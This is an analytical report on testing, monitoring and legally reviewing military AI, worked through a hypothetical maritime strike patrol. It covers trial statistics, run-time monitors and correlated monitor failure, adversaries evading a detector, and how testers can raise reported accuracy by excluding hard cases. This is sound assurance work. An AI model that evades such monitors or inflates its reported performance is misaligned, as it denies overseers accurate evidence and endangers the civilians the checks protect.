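A hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or just over four years at 20 a day. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000.

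The trials also have to be independent. Testers who photograph 300 boats 100 times each have 30,000 pictures. But if the software's mistakes depend mainly on which boat is in the picture, those pictures provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials, and the testers can only claim an error rate below about 1 in 100.

### How good evidence goes out of date

Most of the software's behaviour will probably stay the same after a learned update, but nobody can tell which parts without testing again. Repeating 30,000 trials after every monthly update would mean running about a thousand a day.

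Moving a system to a new theatre weakens the evidence that it is fit for use, even if the software stays the same. Suppose the software misidentifies 1 boat in 10,000 in the strait, and the air force sends it to another coast, where a fifth of the boats are of a kind it has never processed. If it misidentifies 5 per cent of those, its overall error rate rises to about 1 in 100, a hundred times the tested rate.

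Test statistics are even less reliable against an enemy, because he can choose the conditions. A paint scheme that defeats the software may be so rare that it never appears in 30,000 trials, but once an enemy discovers it he can put it on every boat. Paul Scharre describes a mild example in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). American engineers spent days training a system to detect people by having it watch Marines walk around, then challenged eight of the Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who dressed as a fir tree.

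Software agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal, are even harder to test. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), they challenge the assumptions of ordinary testing, including that testers can specify a system's inputs and the limits of its behaviour, that its behaviour is repeatable, and that evidence about it stays current.

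### Limits, simulators and live trials

Developers can make testing easier by narrowing the conditions in which they claim the system works, known as its operational design domain. For the patrol, this might be daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres, no more than 15 boats and only the types of vessel in the training data. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive usually known as JSP 936, requires projects to define this domain and explain it to operators. Projects must also constrain the system, for example by place, time or function, so that people can measure the risks better.

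A limit of this kind protects people only if someone notices when the patrol crosses it. Fog comes in gradually, and software that was not trained on refugee rafts may classify one as an attack craft with high confidence. An enemy could light fires to create smoke. A commander who is short of aircraft may send the patrol out in bad weather anyway. The ministry also accepts that AI will sometimes make errors within its domain.

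A simulator might run 30,000 scenes overnight, including some too dangerous to stage, such as a ferry sailing into the line of fire. But these runs only show how the software performs on a simulated sea, so testers need live trials to check the simulator. If they run 200 scenes both ways and the results always match, then by the same 3/*n* rule the simulator could still be wrong in up to 1.5 per cent of scenes, which is 150 times the failure rate they hope to demonstrate. Simulation is therefore very useful for finding faults, but it provides much weaker evidence that rare faults are absent.

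Participants in Canberra also wanted the system tested against an opponent trying to defeat it. A separate team whose job is to fool the software will probably find weaknesses that its builders missed, though a cleverer enemy might still find more.

### A monitor that can take over

Engineers can also assume that the software will sometimes fail, and add a run-time monitor, a simpler program that checks the main one and switches to a safe action if the main one breaks a limit. Because the monitor is simple, engineers can test it much more thoroughly than the main program. American F-16 fighters have had one since 2014. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force credits it with saving about a dozen pilots.

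This works because the ground is fixed and mapped, and pulling up is nearly always safe. A monitor on the patrol aircraft could similarly block a strike outside the permitted area, after an approval has expired, or before the operator has opened the camera picture. It could not check whether the boat was a trawler, because that would require it to be as capable as the software it monitors. Holding fire is usually safe, but it endangers the supply ship's crew if the attack is real.

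Adding a monitor can also give designers false confidence. If the software makes a dangerous error in 1 case in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 error in 100, the designers might claim that only 1 case in 100,000 gets through. This holds only if the software and the monitor fail independently. If both depend on the same camera and haze causes both to fail, the true figure could be close to 1 in 1,000.

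### Freezing or gating what the software learns

The simplest way to keep test results current is to stop the software learning in service. The aircraft still record data, but engineers use it to train a new version off the aircraft. Under gated learning, the new version goes into service only after it has passed the old tests and a trial alongside the current version, during which it controls nothing, and a named person has approved it. The old version stays available in case something goes wrong.

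Frozen software cannot adapt when the enemy does, so freezing it creates a military disadvantage and may also cause humanitarian harm. A gate that checks only average performance can also let harmful changes through. Suppose the old version mislabelled 200 of 10,000 test pictures and the new one mislabels 100. Total errors have halved, but 60 of the remaining 100 could be pictures of small trawlers that the old version labelled correctly. Operators who had learned to trust the system on small trawlers need to know before the next patrol that they no longer should.

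The same gate should apply to ordinary updates and to changes to the handover rule. If the patrol's designers lower the workload threshold from 70 to 60, the software will take over more often even though it has learned nothing.

### Testing the crew as well

To find out how the operator and the software perform together, an air force has to put real operators through long simulated patrols with a few planted errors. Direct trials will never show that a crew's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, because that would take about 30,000 recommendations, and an operator who gets four an hour would need about two and a half years of eight-hour days to see that many.

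A small exercise can still reveal a serious problem. If an operator refuses 6 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could be between about 12 and 54 per cent. Even at the top of that range, she would miss nearly half of the errors. The exercise does not show how she would behave when the targets are real, or whether another operator would do better.

### The Article 36 review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol binds Australia and Britain but not the United States, which reviews its weapons under its own policy.

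Reviewers normally ask first whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does for blinding lasers. They then ask whether the weapon by its nature causes needless suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a particular target. For the patrol, the hard question is whether the planned use would let the air force distinguish fishing boats from attackers and take precautions. To answer it, lawyers need the error rates, the limits of the domain and the results of the crew exercises as well as the treaty, so a weak test programme undermines the legal review.

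The state reviews its own weapon and need not publish the result. Software that only recommends targets should also be reviewed, even if one could argue that it is not a weapon, because in the strait its label for a target largely determines whether the operator approves the strike.

Most software updates do not need a new review, which would be absurd for a change in the colour of the map. A sensible rule is to repeat it when a change could alter an answer that the earlier reviewers gave. This would happen if:

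- the software took on a new task, for example nominating targets as well as labelling boats;
- the air force added a new class of target or moved the patrol to a different sea;
- the error rate rose above the level the reviewers had relied on;
- the operator had less time, or less evidence, than they had assumed.

A rule that requires a new legal review only after a large change can miss the combined effect of many small ones. Suppose the air force allows any update without review if it raises the error rate by less than 10 percent. After twelve monthly updates, each close to that limit, the software would make about three times as many errors as the version the lawyers reviewed. Engineers should therefore compare each new version with the reviewed one rather than with the previous month's.

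Devitt and colleagues mention the Boeing 737 MAX as a case in which operators and testing authorities knew too little about a system. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down automatically. In its original safety analysis, Boeing assumed that the software could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Engineers later raised this limit to 2.5 degrees, but many of the officials who certified the aircraft did not know. Two crashes killed 346 people. Although the software did not learn, the approval was based on a description of it that was no longer true.

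### Claim, argument, evidence

An assurance case connects all this evidence to a conclusion that other people can check. It consists of a main claim, such as "the patrol is acceptably safe in this strait", smaller claims that would together establish it, the reasoning that links them, and evidence for each smaller claim. Engineers have long used such cases for nuclear plants, oil rigs and aircraft.

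Zoe Porter, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York (2023) extended the method to ethics in *A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems*. The top claim in their pattern is that using a particular system for a particular purpose in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. To support it, a team has to show that the use does enough good, that the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are tolerable, and that the benefits, risks and limits are fairly distributed among those affected. Transparency supports the whole argument by letting people see what they might need to challenge.

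Below is one branch for the strait patrol. The claim is that the operator can refuse a recommendation in the time available, which affects both her autonomy and the risk to the fishermen. The results use the patrol's invented figures.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If she does nothing, no missile is fired | Tests of the release system | Holds |
| She has evidence besides the software's label | Recordings of what was on her screen | Fails, because she had not seen the boat |
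| She has time to use it | Timed trials with busy operators | Fails, because she needs 25 seconds and has 20 |
| She refuses wrong recommendations | An exercise with planted errors | Fails, with 6 of 20 refused |
| She can refuse without being punished | What happened to operators who refused | Unknown |

The top claim needs all five, so it is false, even though a contractor could truthfully say, based on the first row, that the operator can always refuse. The designers can also see from the third row what to change. If further trials show that slower operators need 45 seconds, the alarm would have to sound when boats are 500 metres further away, because a boat travelling at 20 metres a second covers that distance in the extra 25 seconds. That would cause more false alarms, which may lower the catch rate in the fourth row, so the designers would have to run that exercise again.

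The York pattern fits war less well than the hypothetical robot taxi service on which Porter, Habli and colleagues tried it. People in a city may accept some risk from taxis because they can also ride in them. The fishermen share the risk of the patrol but may get no benefit from it, which would be a strong objection in civilian life. Just war theory allows some such risks if they are proportionate, so a military version of the pattern would need to argue explicitly for proportionality rather than simply borrow the civilian idea of a fair share.

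*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli et al., 2025) later put this ethical argument at the top of a larger structure, above arguments for the safety of the whole system and of its learned parts. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) applies a similar idea to American defence, with phases for preparing, establishing and maintaining assurance. For a system that changes, the maintenance phase matters most, because an update can make a documented claim about the system false.

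### The three Canberra tools

The organisers of the 2019 Canberra workshop devised three tools to go with their twenty topics.

The checklist requires a project to describe the military setting and the decisions the AI will support, explain how the AI works with its operators and what prevents misuse, and name its ethical framework. The project must also employ suitable experts and test the system properly. The checklist is useful for a team that has never considered these questions, but a project could complete it without showing that anyone can refuse a strike.

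The risk matrix has a row for each activity, with columns for the ethical issue, the risk, the planned action, the timetable, the intended outcome, the person responsible and the progress so far. Developers have to estimate the risk "to the project objectives" if they don't address the issue. In Devitt and colleagues' example, the issue is unjust bias and the intended outcome is a lower risk to the project, for instance through more "buy-in" from stakeholders. A danger to fishermen could therefore get a low score if nobody would complain about it. An extra column for who gets hurt, and how badly, would easily fix this.

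The third tool, the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, is for larger projects whose ethical risk is above a threshold that the draft does not specify. The contractor has to say when it will carry out legal and ethical tests, how it will supervise subcontractors and how training will reflect the results. The plan also contributes to the Article 36 review. It comes closest to an assurance case, but it describes what a contractor intends to do rather than the results an assurance case has to present. The published version is an example that the defence department has not approved for official use.

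### What happened when people used them

Gaetjens and colleagues carried out the first formal trial, on the imagined successor to Allied IMPACT. They used a modified checklist and all twenty topics, but neither of the other two tools. One person did the work in about eight weeks. The trial produced recommendations and seven risk scenarios, which they didn't test.

The trial changed no design because the system did not yet exist, but some of its advice would have changed one. Gaetjens and colleagues advise developers to consider a slower or less accurate algorithm if it reasons more like people do, and not to assume that the most efficient algorithm is the most helpful. They also warn that exhaustive testing may be impossible when allied countries contribute components without revealing how they work. Nobody independent checked the method. Kate Devitt, its lead author, was a co-author of the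 trial and one of the experts interviewed for it. The three co-authors do criticise the method, asking for a glossary, worked examples and a way to identify which topics matter most.

The second trial involved a real product, Athena AI. Roberson and colleagues report in their article that the project team added to the software's training to reduce ethical risk, and made every neural network traceable to its training data, its test results and the standard it had to meet. Operators can see confidence levels and the probability of blast damage. These changes are worthwhile, but the article gives no error rates from before or after them, so a reader cannot tell whether the changes protected anyone.

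The article mentions an independent evaluation by a team at the Defence Science and Technology Group but gives no results. That group is independent of the company, but it is part of the defence department and helped plan the Canberra workshop. The closest published outside evidence is the UNSW experiment, which tested mock-up labels modelled on Athena's rather than the product itself. Accurate labels did not significantly improve cadets' decisions.

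### What binds projects in 2026

Britain has the most detailed published rules of the three countries. The Ministry of Defence calls JSP 936 its principal policy framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI. Under it, a project must assess its ethical risks at the start and again after any material change. The body running the project can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee, and severe or critical ones go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. If severe harm is occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, the project must stop safely until people can manage the danger.

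Each large defence organisation must also give an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check. All these organisations have appointed a senior officer responsible for AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

How senior an official must be to approve a risk depends on how much of it would remain if the safeguards worked as intended. This is a serious weakness for a human-machine team. If the patrol's managers count the operator's approval as a working safeguard, they may rate a severe risk as moderate, and a more junior official can then approve it. Managers should have to show how often she catches errors before they count her approval as a safeguard.

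The UK Ministry of Defence admits that JSP 936 is in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Projects that cannot comply may assess the extra risk and plan a route to compliance. Outsiders cannot judge the second part, which contains the risk assessment toolkit, because it is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for British defence AI teams. In December 2025 the ministry was considering how to refresh its policy, and its ethics panel asked it to explain what "AI assurance" means. Pulse Augur lists a 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow on the practical challenges of implementing JSP 936.

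Less is public about which rules bind Australian projects. The duty to review new weapons applies, and Australia has told the UN about its nine stages of control. But the Canberra method does not represent the government's views, and the government-wide policy on responsible AI that took effect in September 2024 exempted the defence portfolio. In 2022 Gaetjens and colleagues urged the defence department to set rules on accountability, training and data, but acknowledged they had not fully examined its existing policies.

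American policy has moved towards faster fielding. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut the office that independently oversees operational testing from 94 people to 46. In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, he said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and listed testing and certification among possible obstacles to rapid fielding. Officials could seek waivers from requirements not set by statute.

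*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) follows an imagined targeting program through the Pentagon's route for buying software. The required test strategy covers AI well when officials also use supplementary guidance on measures and operating conditions. But the core rules omit some of that material, so a hurried manager could satisfy them with a much thinner plan.

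### Does assurance turn moral questions into paperwork?

In September 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and had treated the work as documentation. They had left many hazards open or unclassified, including some that a careful look might have exposed.

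Ethical claims are even easier to fake than safety claims, because no crash exposes a false one. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes how hard it is to find objective criteria for judging an assurance case, which ideally would lead every auditor to the same verdict. If auditors disagree about a machine's safety function, they will surely also disagree about whether a risk to fishermen is tolerable.

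Testers can also change the apparent result without lying. In *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, researchers had a language model sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic. Its reported accuracy rose when they excluded questions whose correct topic was disputed. A contractor could raise a system's reported accuracy the same way by leaving out boats that experts found hard to identify, even though those boats are the most likely to lead to someone's death.

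Independent auditors would help, although *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) found that incentives and scarce resources limit what outside assurance can achieve. A contractor that pays the auditor and faces an approval deadline has a reason to withhold bad news. Haddon-Cave wanted armed forces to keep safety cases but make them shorter and concentrate on real risks. He also wanted an independent authority to oversee military aviation, which Britain set up in 2010.

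Part of the objection holds even when everyone is honest. Evidence that the operator needs 45 seconds does not settle how many mistaken deaths would be acceptable to protect the supply ship, or whether a machine may select people to kill. JSP 936 more or less assumes an answer to the second question. The ministry accepts that a concept might be impossible to deliver ethically, but considers it "much more likely" that any given concept could succeed if teams follow the process. A process that starts from this assumption will tend to produce better weapons but reject very few concepts.

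Still, an air force without an assurance case would face the same moral questions and could avoid them more easily. The branch of the case about refusing a strike replaces a vague assurance that a human is in control with a claim that could be proved false by timing the operator. This matters only if the air force decides before the trials what result would stop the project, and gives somebody outside it the power to enforce that decision. If the minimum is 25 seconds of looking time and the operator gets 20, the patrol does not fly until the designers have changed the system.
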